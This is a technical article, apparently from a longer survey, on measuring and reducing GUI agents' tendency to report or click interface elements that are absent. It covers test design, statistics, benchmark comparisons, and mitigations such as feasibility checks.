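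The wording of the question must not remind the model of what such pages usually have. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used such reminders in a test with ordinary photographs, computer-generated pictures and medical scans. GPT-5 answered 78.3% of questions correctly on the original pictures and 46.7% on pictures edited to contradict expectations. On the edited pictures, it gave the expected but wrong answer 51.3% of the time. Because the reminders made this a stress test, the error rate may be higher than in ordinary use.

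The design of the "not found" option can affect the results. In Xie and colleagues' grounding prompts, the model outputs whether the target is present and gives a box of four zeros if it isn't. Software that ignores the first field would read those zeros as a click in the top left corner. *EchoPath* (2026) uses empty coordinates instead, which is safer. But its prompt asks for the same response whether the target is missing or ambiguous, and allows coordinates only when the model is confident. A removal test should have separate answers for "not found" and "cannot tell".

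Click tests also depend on the size of the image. Jahin and Parvez report that some providers shrink large screenshots without notice. Anthropic's limit was 1,568 pixels on the longer side, and OpenAI's was about 1,024. When they ran ScreenSpot-Pro with Claude Sonnet, they had to rescale the coordinates for 1,297 of 1,581 items. A tester can prevent this hidden shrinking by resizing every screenshot to a known size below the provider's limit.

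### Scoring the answers

A model may report a "Place Order" button where the tester removed "Submit", so the test needs a rule for near-synonyms. It makes sense to score by the button's function. The tester lists acceptable names in advance, such as "Send", "Pay Now" and "Place Order", and counts a report of any of them as a report of the missing button. The tester also checks the page against this list, so a form that still has a working "Place Order" button doesn't count as a removal.

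Hedged answers need a rule too.

| Answer about a removed Submit button | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "It's at the bottom right." | Present |
| "It's probably at the bottom right." | Present, because the doubt concerns only the position |
| "I can't see one, but forms like this usually have one." | Absent |
| "There may be one further down the page." | Unclear |
| Coordinates, although the prompt allowed "not found" | Present |
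| No answer because of a technical failure | Excluded and counted separately |

Sun and colleagues similarly sort answers into correct, biased and other, and keep failed requests separate. If many answers are unclear, the tester can calculate lower and upper bounds for the false report rate by counting all the unclear answers first as "absent" and then as "present". Yuan and colleagues did this in a related test, where people judged whether clicks outside the target would still have had the right effect. Their estimate was 6.4%, with bounds of 6.1% and 10.8%.

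A language model can score long descriptions, but it shouldn't need the screenshot. Sun and colleagues give their judge only the question, the answer and the scoring rules, which is the better choice for a removal test. A judge that also receives the image might have the same layout prior as the model being tested, wrongly detect the missing button and approve the false report. Jin and colleagues do have their judge model check every element an agent mentions against the image, which works for ordinary screenshots, where nobody has prepared a list of what is missing.

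Two people should independently score a sample of the answers. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond chance, from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Two reviewers in Yuan and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.95 on 60 clicks. A much lower value in a removal test would suggest that the rules for scoring hedged answers are too vague.

Yuan and colleagues also recorded their rules and thresholds, with timestamps, before producing the data they would apply them to. This is especially important for the list of synonyms and the boundaries of the conventional place, because a tester who has already seen the clicks could easily draw the boundaries to include them.

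### A worked example with 200 pages

The following numbers are invented. A tester prepares 100 forms and 100 video pages and asks a model the yes/no question about each.

| Condition | Reported present | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 192 of 200 | 96% |
| Unrelated element removed | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Expected element removed | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Unexpected element absent | 16 of 200 | 8% |

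Removing the expected element cut reports of it from 192 to 60, so the model was using the image. Removing something else had almost no effect, so the editing itself did little harm. The prior effect is 30% − 8% = 22 percentage points.

Both false-report rates come from the same 200 pages, so the right test compares the two answers on each page. Suppose the model reported both absent elements on 10 pages.

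| | Unexpected element reported | Unexpected element not reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected element reported | 10 | 50 |
| Expected element not reported | 6 | 134 |

Pages where the two answers agree don't help to distinguish the conditions. McNemar's test uses only the 50 and 6 pages where they differ, called discordant pairs. If expectation made no difference, each discordant page would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the numbers should be close to 28 and 28. With *b* = 50 and *c* = 6, the test statistic is

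χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 43² / 56 ≈ 33.0

The 1 in the formula is a continuity correction, which adjusts for pages coming in whole numbers and makes a significant result slightly less likely. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the pages were independent, chance alone would produce a value of at least 33.0 about once in 100 million tests. GUI-Perturbed uses the same formula but switches to an exact calculation for fewer than 25 discordant pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the prior effect is about 15 to 29 points, again assuming independent pages.

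A tester who runs several questions or models may get some significant results by chance. Jahin and Parvez handle this with the Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter for the smallest p-values. With six tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008, the next below 0.05 / 5, and so on until one fails.

The click test then helps explain the 22 points. Say the tester moves and removes the button on all 200 pages and offers "not found", and the model still returns coordinates on 50 pages. Of these 50 clicks, 31 land in the conventional place, 6 in the gap and 13 elsewhere. If the conventional place and the gap each cover 2% of the screen, random clicking would put about one click in each. When the tester asks for the unexpected button on the same screenshots, the model returns 14 clicks, and only 2 land in that conventional place. This would be good evidence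 of a layout prior, with a smaller contribution from the gap.

### Sensitivity and readiness to say yes

The rates of 96% and 30% depend on both how well the model distinguishes pages with the button from pages without it and how readily it says yes. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. It assumes that each page gives the model some amount of evidence for the button and that the model says yes when the amount exceeds a cutoff. It also assumes that the amount follows a bell curve for pages without the button and another bell curve, with a higher mean, for pages with it.

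Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. (It is unrelated to the *c* in McNemar's test.) With *H* for the share of originals reported present, *F* for the false report rate and *z* for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve,

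*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 1.75 − (−0.52) ≈ 2.28

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2 = −(1.75 − 0.52) / 2 ≈ −0.61

These results use unrounded values of *z*. A *d*′ of 0 would mean the model can't tell the two kinds of page apart, so 2.28 means it usually can. The negative criterion means it is biased toward answering yes. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, it would report the button on about 87% of the originals and 13% of the pages without it. It would miss about 26 buttons instead of 8, but make about 26 false reports instead of 60.

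These figures don't show whether the model tends to answer yes in general or only for expected elements. To find out, the tester can add unexpected buttons to a set of pages, such as a Play button on a form, and ask about them. If the model reports 160 of 200 added buttons, that hit rate and its 16 false reports give a *d*′ of 2.25 and a criterion of +0.28. It would then distinguish present from absent about equally well for both kinds of element but need much less evidence to report an expected one, which is the pattern a prior would produce.

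The formulas fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of pages.

### Repeated answers, shared templates and familiar pages

Models can answer the same question differently each time. Five answers per page give a better estimate for that page, but 1,000 answers to 200 pages are still a sample of 200 pages. The tester can use the majority answer for each page in McNemar's test and report the individual answers separately. The individual answers help the tester tell whether a 30% false report rate comes from a model that reports the missing button every time on 60 of the 200 pages or 30% of the time on every page. Repeating the question would help only in the second case.

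Pages with the same template create a similar problem. Suppose the 200 pages come from 40 templates, with five pages each. If a model invents a Submit button on one page of a template, it will probably do the same on the others. When *m* pages share a template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 pages carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. The confidence interval for the prior effect widens from 15–29 points to about 10–34 points.

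The tester can use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval without knowing *ρ*. The bootstrap draws 40 templates at random with replacement, keeps all the pages of each, calculates the prior effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Yuan and colleagues use the same method but resample pages instead of templates, because clicks on the same page aren't independent.

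The model may also recognize public pages from training, as the phone agents may have recognized particular apps. Sun and colleagues mention this risk for pictures from the web. They add that computer-generated pictures may reflect patterns learned by the model that made them, so using an image generator to make new checkout pages isn't a safe alternative.

New, unpublished pages are safer than public ones, which the model may have memorized. A public page can still be informative if its button was in an unusual place. The tester removes the button, closes the space, and sees where the model clicks. A click at the button's old position suggests that the model has memorized the page, while a click at the conventional place suggests a general layout prior. If the tester has both new and public pages, a much larger effect on the public ones would also suggest memorization.

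### When the test finds no effect

Suppose the model had reported 18 expected and 16 unexpected elements, again with 10 pages in common. The discordant pairs would be 8 and 6. The prior effect would be 1 point, with a confidence interval from about −3 to +5 points. This would show that, on these pages and with this question, the prior probably adds no more than about 5 points to the false report rate, but it would not prove that the model has no layout prior.

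If the test gives a null result, the prior may still exist but have little influence because the blank space is so obvious. Smaller buttons or lower resolution might then reveal it. The yes/no answers could also hide a change in the model's probabilities, which the tester can check if the provider makes them available. A model that rejects absent buttons in a yes/no question may still click when the prompt asks for coordinates, so a null result for one question doesn't rule out an effect for the others.

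Some null results are not evidence about the prior. If the model reports 95% of both expected and unexpected elements, its rate of false reports is too high for a difference to show. If it misses most of the original buttons, it may be unable to read the screenshots. Visible editing traces could also lead it to report the expected element as absent, which is another reason to include real pages that never had the button.

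Detecting a small effect requires a larger test. If the answers differ on 10% of pages, detecting a prior effect of 5 points with 80% probability takes about 310 independent pages. With five pages per template and a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 930 pages, so adding new templates helps more than adding pages from the old ones.

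## How often do models correctly say that an element is missing?

Published rejection rates range from 0% to 78%, and one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has scored 6%, 64% and 68% on different benchmarks. The figures come from three sets of ordinary screenshots, each paired with a request for something it doesn't show. The scores therefore measure how often models turn down such requests. They provide much less information about layout priors, because none of the benchmarks removes anything from a page.

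### GUI-HalluBench

Zhang and colleagues, who gave fabricated elements and confusion errors their names, presented GUI-HalluBench at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. The benchmark has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese items. In about 60% of them, the requested element is absent. In the rest, the element is present but has a lookalike nearby. For example, the requested element might be a "Tennis" icon on a page that also has "Table Tennis".

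The researchers collected about 5,000 screenshots, and software and annotators listed the elements on each. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max) then received each screenshot with its list, and each model suggested an element that would suit the page but wasn't there. For a phone's control center, they suggested "Dark Mode", "Security Lock" and "Battery Saver". An annotator chose "Security Lock", although the screen already had a lock icon for screen rotation. A model that clicks that icon when asked for "Security Lock" has arguably made a confusion error, but the benchmark counts it as a fabrication. Three more annotators checked every label and agreed unanimously in 96.7% of cases.

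The table shows the rejection rates for ten of the 14 unmodified models. The last column is a parsing score, explained below.

| Model | Year | English | Chinese | Parsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 | 2024 | 71.6% | 70.0% | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 69.4% | 67.4% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2025 | 67.8% | 69.6% | 58.1 |
| Claude Computer Use | 2024 | 66.7% | 65.9% | 37.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 2025 | 64.0% | 66.4% | 55.7 |
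| GUI-Owl-7B | 2025 | 62.5% | 63.7% | 55.4 |
| Jedi-7B | 2025 | 43.5% | 39.1% | 35.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 2025 | 41.1% | 38.1% | 26.7 |
| CogAgent-9B | 2024 | 33.6% | 36.4% | 38.4 |
| SeeClick | 2024 | 25.1% | 22.8% | – |

With roughly 600 absent targets per language, each rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the order of the top few models means little. The top three in both languages are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a relative of Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max suggested the absent elements, so the top three may have had an advantage on questions that they or their relatives helped to write.

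The larger gap is between general-purpose models and most of the specialized GUI agents, possibly because the agents were trained on grounding datasets in which every instruction has a target. GUI-Owl and GUI-Actor, which also scored 62.5% in English, are exceptions among the agents.

### What counted as a rejection

The paper's grounding prompt ends with "The output must be only [x1,y1,x2,y2]." If the element is missing, a model has to disobey that instruction to get the item right. According to the supplement, a response counts as a rejection if it contains no box coordinates and explicitly says that the element doesn't exist or can't be located. Software searches for phrases such as "no such icon" or "not found", and a language model judges the unclear cases.

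Under these rules, four zeros count as a false report and an empty answer counts as a failure. The rate therefore depends on both whether a model detects that the element is missing and whether it breaks the required format, so a model that always kept to the format would score 0%.

The supplement also breaks the results down by platform, but those numbers look like a copying error. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores for mobile, desktop and web are 58.1%, 62.2% and 67.8%. In the main results, these are its parsing average, English accuracy on lookalikes and English rejection rate. The claim that phone screens are the hardest depends on this breakdown, so the platform scores need to be recalculated.

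### Would anyone expect these elements?

The published examples of absent targets include icons for PowerPoint, a bus ticket and buying an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Few pages would lead a user to expect any of these in a particular place. The researchers did ask for elements that fit the page's theme, but a missing "Security Lock" button in a control center is normal, unlike a missing Submit button on a checkout form.

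In an example closer to the missing Submit button, a model asked to find November 17 gave a location on a calendar that didn't show that date. Even there, the surrounding dates may indicate where the date would be, as with the missing calculator key.

The benchmark also doesn't pair expected elements with unexpected ones on the same pages. A model with a strong layout prior could do well on it because most questions don't trigger the prior.

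### Does poor parsing cause fabrication?

Zhang and colleagues argue in the conference abstract of *Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* that models fabricate elements because they parse the screen badly. Parsing means listing every element on the screen with its meaning and its bounding box. The parsing score averages the share of listed boxes that match a real element, the share of real elements that the model found, and how similar the descriptions are for the matches.

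The evidence is a set of rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The published values match a calculation on 13 models. Two of these are copies that the researchers fine-tuned on both parsing data and absent targets, so their scores would rise on both measures whether or not one causes the other. The second column excludes them.

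| Correlation of the parsing score with | 13 models | 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall hallucination score | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| English rejection rate | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Chinese rejection rate | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The strong correlation is with the overall score, half of which is accuracy in finding real elements among lookalikes. It makes sense that a model that draws accurate boxes in one task also does so in the other. The correlations with rejection are weaker, and with 11 models, a correlation below about 0.62 isn't significant at the 5% level.

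Results for individual models don't fit well with the claim that models with better parsing reject more absent elements. GPT-4o scored 20.2 on parsing and GUI-Owl-7B scored 55.4, but GPT-4o rejected more absent elements in both languages. Claude and CogAgent parse about equally well, but Claude rejected twice as many absent elements as CogAgent in English.

This may be partly because the parsing score depends heavily on coordinates. Only 4.3% of the boxes that GPT-4o listed on English screens matched a real element. It may have read the screen well but placed the boxes badly, and a model doesn't need accurate boxes to report correctly that there is no PowerPoint icon. Poor parsing could still cause some fabrications, for example when a model misreads a label. One could test this by giving a model a correct list of the elements and checking whether it then rejects more absent ones.

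### The 54 infeasible items in OSWorld-G

OSWorld-G, from *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, has 564 items, 510 with a target and 54 infeasible ones without. Its screenshots come from runs of earlier agents on desktop tasks. The infeasible items imitate bad instructions from a user or an agent's planner, such as a request to open Firefox when the screen shows no Firefox icon. Such instructions are realistic because in many systems one model decides what to click and another has to find it.

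In the original 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 21 of the 54 targets (38.9%) and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL rejected 10 (18.5%). OS-Atlas-7B and the two Jedi models rejected four each. The other eight models, including OpenAI's Operator and UI-TARS-72B, rejected none. The Jedi models' result is surprising because their training data included the 2.6 million mismatched pairs of instructions and screenshots.

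With so few items, each one changes the rejection rate by almost 2 percentage points, and Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 53%. The small number also means rejection hardly affects the overall score. A model that found every real target and never rejected anything would score 510 / 564 = 90.4%. UI-TARS-72B never rejected anything and still scored 57.1% overall, well above Gemini's 45.2%.

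### Altered instructions in VenusBench-GD

*VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, with 900 refusal items among its 6,166. The researchers wrote these by taking instructions that correctly described an element and changing the wording, or the element's stated position, appearance or type, until nothing on the screen matched. For example, one instruction is to find text in the upper right corner when that text is in the upper left.

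Many of these items therefore describe a real element incorrectly. It is debatable whether a model should refuse them all. If a user names the wrong corner but quotes the text exactly, a helpful assistant might click the text and mention the mistake, but the benchmark counts that as an error.

Zhou and colleagues describe some models that click the place named in the instruction even though the element isn't there, and others that click a different object. In the first case, the instruction supplied the position, so the click can't be evidence of a layout prior. The researchers blame too much reliance on the text of the request.

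The printed prompt lets the model answer [-1, -1] if it thinks the task is infeasible, an option GUI-HalluBench doesn't offer. But the prompt's only example of an infeasible task is one "not related to the image", which doesn't cover tasks that get a detail of a real page wrong. The scoring accepts only [-1, -1] as a refusal, so a model that explains in its own words that the element is missing gets no credit.

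With English instructions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly said that an element was missing 78.1% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate was 63.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 51.3% for UI-Venus-Ground-72B, 43.0% for GPT-4o, 40.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Many specialized agents scored 0%, including Holo1.5-72B, which was the best model at finding elements in the basic tasks. Each model received its recommended prompt format, and some of those formats may not have allowed a refusal.

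Neither larger size nor written reasoning reliably helped models reject requests for missing elements. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 4B model rejected 31.6% of these requests, the 8B model 63.8% and the 30B model 25.6%. A version of the 8B model that reasons in writing did much better than the ordinary one on tasks that involve comparing prices or dates, but about the same on refusals. The language of the request mattered more, at least for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose rejection rate fell to 67.4% with Chinese instructions.

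People score 17.8 percentage points higher than the best model on refusals. If that model is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 78.1%, the human rate is about 96%. So the items are mostly clear to people, even if the right response to some is debatable.

### The same models on different benchmarks

Several models appear in the English results of all three benchmarks. The OSWorld-G figure for Qwen3-VL-8B is the one from *T2T Technical Report*.

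| Model | GUI-HalluBench | OSWorld-G | VenusBench-GD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8% | 5.6% | 63.8% |
| Jedi-7B | 43.5% | 7.4% | 11.0% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 34.7% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 41.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aguvis-7B | 38.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGround-7B | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

UI-TARS, Aguvis and UGround never refused on VenusBench-GD, where the printed prompt allows refusal, but supposedly refused in about 40% of cases on GUI-HalluBench, where the prompt forbids it. If refusals depended mainly on whether the models followed the prompt, they should have been more common on VenusBench-GD.

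Easier absent targets could explain some of the difference, since a PowerPoint icon is easier to rule out than text in the wrong corner. But that alone can't explain a jump from zero to 40% if these models are unable to refuse at all. Perhaps the researchers used different prompts, or the language model that judged unclear answers in GUI-HalluBench accepted too much garbled output as correct. Publishing the raw answers would settle it. Until then, the absolute rates for the specialized agents are unreliable, and comparing rates across benchmarks is a mistake.

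### Scores for models from 2026

These refusal scores are all for models from 2024 and 2025. Developers of newer models tend to advertise overall grounding accuracy. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to answer [-1, -1] when an element is absent. The Venus Team at Ant Group, which built both the model and VenusBench-GD, claims superior accuracy on refusal items, but its headline result is 75.0% on the whole benchmark.

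An overall score of 75.0% is compatible with any rejection rate. A model could reach it by rejecting none of the 900 absent targets and finding about 88% of the targets that were present, or by rejecting all 900 and finding only about 71%.

The same team used infeasible instructions as difficult training examples for its next model, according to *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026). It tested that model on VenusBench-GD and on a version of OSWorld-G with reworded instructions. It describes both as tests of finding elements and does not mention refusals in that description.

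Buyers also can't tell from a model's overall score or rank on OSWorld-G whether an agent will stop when the Submit button is missing. The leaderboard LLM Reference's *OSWorld-G* lists eight developer-reported results, from 61.6% to 87.4%, and has no separate column for refusals. Even the highest, from Nex-N2.5-Pro, is below the 90.4% that a model could score without ever saying that an element is missing.

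### Why the false rejection rate matters

A model that always answers "not found" would correctly reject every absent element, so a rejection rate means little without the false rejection rate, the share of present elements that the model wrongly says are absent. The main results of GUI-HalluBench, OSWorld-G and VenusBench-GD don't include this rate. They count false rejections together with clicks in the wrong place, as failures to find the target.

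The published accuracies put an upper limit on how often a model wrongly says that an element is missing. If a model finds 63% of the elements that are present, it can have wrongly rejected at most the other 37%. The table gives this limit for the English results of VenusBench-GD, using all 5,266 items that have a target.

| Model | Rejection rate | Present elements found | Highest possible false rejection rate |
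| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.1% | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.8% | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 51.3% | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.7% | 9.8% | 90.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B distinguishes present from absent elements, since 78.1% is far above its limit of 36.9%. The limits for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to show whether those models do. Both probably missed most targets by giving bad coordinates, but models that refuse at random could get the same scores.

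How much a given false rejection rate matters depends on how often elements are really missing. Let *a* be the share of requests whose target is absent, *R* the rejection rate and *F* the false rejection rate. The share of rejections that are correct is

*aR* / (*aR* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

The table uses an invented model with *R* = 70% and *F* = 5%. The first three rows use each benchmark's share of absent targets, and the last assumes that one request in 100 has no target.

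| Setting | Absent targets | Rejections that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GUI-HalluBench | 60% | 95% |
| VenusBench-GD | 14.6% | 71% |
| OSWorld-G | 9.6% | 60% |
| Ordinary use (assumed) | 1% | 12% |

In the last row, ten of the 1,000 requests are for missing elements. The model rejects seven of these, but it also rejects about 50 of the 990 requests for elements that are on the screen. A user would soon learn to ignore its rejections. For at least half of them to be correct, the model would have to cut its false rejection rate to about 0.7%.

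A rate that low is hard to measure, partly because benchmarks contain errors. Zhou and colleagues had annotators check 500 items from OSWorld-G without telling them which benchmark the items came from. In 2.4% of the items, the marked area contained nothing that matched the instruction. If nothing elsewhere on the screen matched either, a correct rejection would be counted as a false one, so someone would have to review every apparent false rejection by hand.

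The two errors also have different consequences. If an agent wrongly says that the Submit button is missing, the user has to step in, or the agent can look again. If the button really is missing and the agent clicks where it should be, the click may do nothing, or it may hit Cancel and lose the form. A developer might accept several false rejections to prevent one such click, but needs to know the rates of both errors to decide how many. All three benchmarks include hundreds of present targets, so their developers could calculate the unreported false rejection rate from answers they have already collected.

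## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prompted models to list every element on the screen with its coordinates before locating the target. They think poor parsing causes fabrication, so a model that has just listed the whole page should detect that the target is missing. They also fine-tuned two models on data that included absent targets. The table shows the results of both methods on GUI-HalluBench, in percent.

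| Model | Absent targets rejected, English | Absent targets rejected, Chinese | Right element among lookalikes, English | Right element among lookalikes, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| with the list-first prompt | 68.5 | 70.2 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| after fine-tuning | 74.3 | 76.9 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 63.9 |
| with the list-first prompt | 65.0 | 68.3 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
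| after fine-tuning | 67.9 | 70.3 | 68.6 | 69.7 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B in English, the prompt raised the rejection rate by 0.7 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 600 absent targets. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Claude, and two languages, all eight rejection rates rose by 0.6 to 2.5 points, so the prompt probably has some effect. The average gain on rejection was only about half the gain on lookalikes, although the paper describes the benefit as particularly evident for rejection.

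The wording of the prompt may explain the weak result. Like the benchmark's ordinary prompt, it ends with an instruction to output a single box and nothing else, which rules out a rejection. A model that followed this instruction literally would also omit the list, the step that was supposed to help. A deeper problem is that the same model produces the list from the same image. If a layout prior leads it to list a Submit button that isn't on the screen, the second step will find the button on the list.

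Listing the elements makes the answer longer. One of the benchmark's desktop screens has 24 texts and 19 icons. If each entry takes 25 tokens, the list adds more than 1,000 tokens to an answer that otherwise needs about 20.

A prompt can also explicitly allow the model to answer that the target is absent. The T2T report by Xie and colleagues contains two prompts that differ on this point. The first instructs the model to prefer a best guess. The second allows the model to report absence, and a further step then checks the cropped region. The first prompt suits a caller who already knows that the button is on the screen, but is a poor choice otherwise.

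### Training on absent targets

Fine-tuning helped more than prompting. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate by 6.5 points in English and 7.3 in Chinese, and InternVL's by 3.9 in both. The models also became more accurate at finding the right element among lookalikes, so they had not simply learned to refuse more often. The fine-tuned Qwen model still reported about a quarter of the absent English targets as present.

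It isn't clear which part of the training produced the improvement. Of the roughly 1.24 million training examples, only 10,000 concerned lookalikes or absent targets. Another 20,000 taught the models to parse screens, and about 970,000 were ordinary grounding tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not train a version without those 10,000 examples, which would have shown how much they contributed.

The new examples also resemble the benchmark. The screenshots came from separate sources, but the researchers invented the absent elements with the same procedure, so the models may have learned what kind of element this procedure tends to produce. A different kind of absent target, such as a Submit button deleted from a checkout form, would be a fairer test.

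The training ran on eight A100 GPUs for three passes through the data. The method also required an annotator to review the generated examples and remove the bad ones.

### Training an agent to describe the screen first

Jin and colleagues used much less data, 9,000 examples, and changed how the agent reasons before it acts. The agent first describes the layout and key elements of the screenshot, then relates them to the goal and the steps so far. Next, it chooses an action and checks that the action matches its reasoning. The researchers taught agents this format by training them on 3,000 examples with reasoning written by a larger Qwen model. They then used 6,000 more examples for reinforcement learning, in which the agents produced their own answers and were rewarded for good ones.

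Three models judged the answers to a set of error-prone requests. The table gives the share of answers that each model labeled as hallucinated, before and after training.

| Agent | Gemini 3 as judge | Seed-1.8 as judge | Qwen3-VL as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 56.6% → 24.5% | 56.7% → 26.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 39.0% → 23.0% | 41.8% → 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 38.5% → 21.6% | 40.2% → 23.0% |

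The improvement is large with every judge, although for GUI-Owl it is twice as large with Gemini as with Seed. But fabricated elements are only one of the eight types of error that these rates combine. The paper charts the rates by type and attributes the gains mainly to fewer mistakes about how elements relate to each other, fewer ignored instructions and more consistent reasoning. The judges also named only the first error they found in each answer, so an invented button could go uncounted if another mistake came before it.

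Besides the chart, the paper gives one example of an invented element. Asked to return to the previous screen, Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked a "back arrow" in the empty bottom left corner. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's prior expectations, and many Android phones do have a back button in that corner. The trained agent detected that the screen had no such button and used the system's Back command instead. This is the desired behavior, but the agent had an easy alternative, which a checkout page without a Submit button may not offer.

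Ordinary grounding also improved. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 22.6% to 31.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.8% to 48.8% for UI-TARS-1.5. These gains don't measure how the models handle absent elements, because every target in that benchmark exists. The reinforcement learning was essential to the gains, since training on the written examples alone, even with the new reasoning format, lowered both models' accuracy there.

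The new format accounts for part of the reduction in errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucination rate, as judged by Gemini, fell to 25.0% with the format and to 35.8% with the same two training stages but without it. However, the format requires the agent to write a description, a plan and a self-check at every step.

A third of the 9,000 examples were grounding tasks, and the correct action in all of them was a click, so they can teach an agent to find buttons but not to notice that one is missing.

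### A separate check before the click

A developer can have another model check beforehand whether the request is possible, instead of training the model that clicks. *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system that divides grounding among several models. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the screenshot and the instruction, writes out its reasoning and then judges whether the instruction can be carried out. If so, Gemini also narrows down the region, and another model chooses the point to click.

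On OSWorld-G, this check correctly rejected 37 of the 54 infeasible items (68.5%) and wrongly rejected about 17 of the 510 feasible ones (3.3%). The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected only 21 of the 54 infeasible items in the benchmark's original results, where it also had to supply the coordinates. Kwak and colleagues attribute the improvement to separating deliberation from decision, but they changed the question and asked for written reasoning at the same time, so either change could be responsible.

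A stricter configuration of the check rejected 78.0% of the infeasible items and 5.3% of the feasible ones. It caught about five more absent targets than the milder version, but also refused about ten more real ones. They chose the milder version to interrupt users less often.

The false rejection rate may be higher on other screens. Kwak and colleagues switched the check off for ScreenSpot-Pro because all of its targets exist, so they have no rate for dense professional software, where a real button is easiest to overlook. The check also can't catch errors that arise after it has run. For example, another model in the system then rewrites vague instructions, and they describe how "Save the document" might become a request for a button labeled "Save" next to the file name. If the page only has a floppy-disk icon, a feasible request has become a request for a button that doesn't exist.

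The whole system is also slow, averaging 21.5 seconds per task, although most of that time presumably went into the repeated zooming rather than the check. The researchers expect a better-engineered version to be much faster.

### When the check does more good than harm

Suppose that, without the check, the agent would click something whenever the target is absent and would click correctly whenever it is present. As before, *a* is the share of requests whose target is absent, *R* is the rejection rate and *F* is the false rejection rate. The check prevents an error in a share *aR* of requests and causes one in a share (1 − *a*)*F*. The two are equal when

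*a* = *F* / (*R* + *F*) = 0.033 / (0.685 + 0.033) ≈ 0.046

The check therefore prevents more errors than it causes if more than about 4.6% of requests, or one in 22, are for something that isn't there. For the stricter configuration, the threshold is 6.4%.

| Share of targets absent | Errors prevented per 1,000 requests | Errors caused per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6.9 | 32.7 |
| 4.6% | 31.5 | 31.5 |
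| 9.6% (as in OSWorld-G) | 65.8 | 29.8 |

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on only 54 absent targets and about 17 false rejections. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 55% to 79% for *R* and 2.1% to 5.3% for *F*, so the threshold could be from about 3% to 9%.

The first assumption, that the agent always clicks, is realistic for this system because UI-TARS-72B, the model that picks the final point, rejected nothing in the original OSWorld-G results. The second assumption is too generous because the full system finds only about 69% of targets. Some false rejections therefore do no harm, since the agent would have missed the button anyway. If false rejections were equally likely for targets it would hit and targets it would miss, the threshold would fall to about 3.2%.

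The two errors also rarely do equal damage. If a false click does *k* times as much harm as the unnecessary interruption from a false rejection, the threshold becomes *F* / (*kR* + *F*). When only 1% of targets are absent, the check is still worthwhile if a false click does at least five times as much harm. That ratio is plausible on a payment page, where the click might hit Cancel, but less plausible when searching for a menu entry.

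A developer can also have the agent run the check only before submitting, deleting or paying. The agent will then make fewer unnecessary stops than if it ran the check before every click.

### Looking again at the chosen spot

MEGA-GUI checks the request before the agent has chosen a point. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LookAgain*, check afterwards, and the same model does both jobs. It has two commands:

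1. With `locate`, the model proposes a box. Software draws a red dot with a ring around it at the center of the box, cuts out a patch of 512 × 512 pixels around the dot, and shows the patch to the model.
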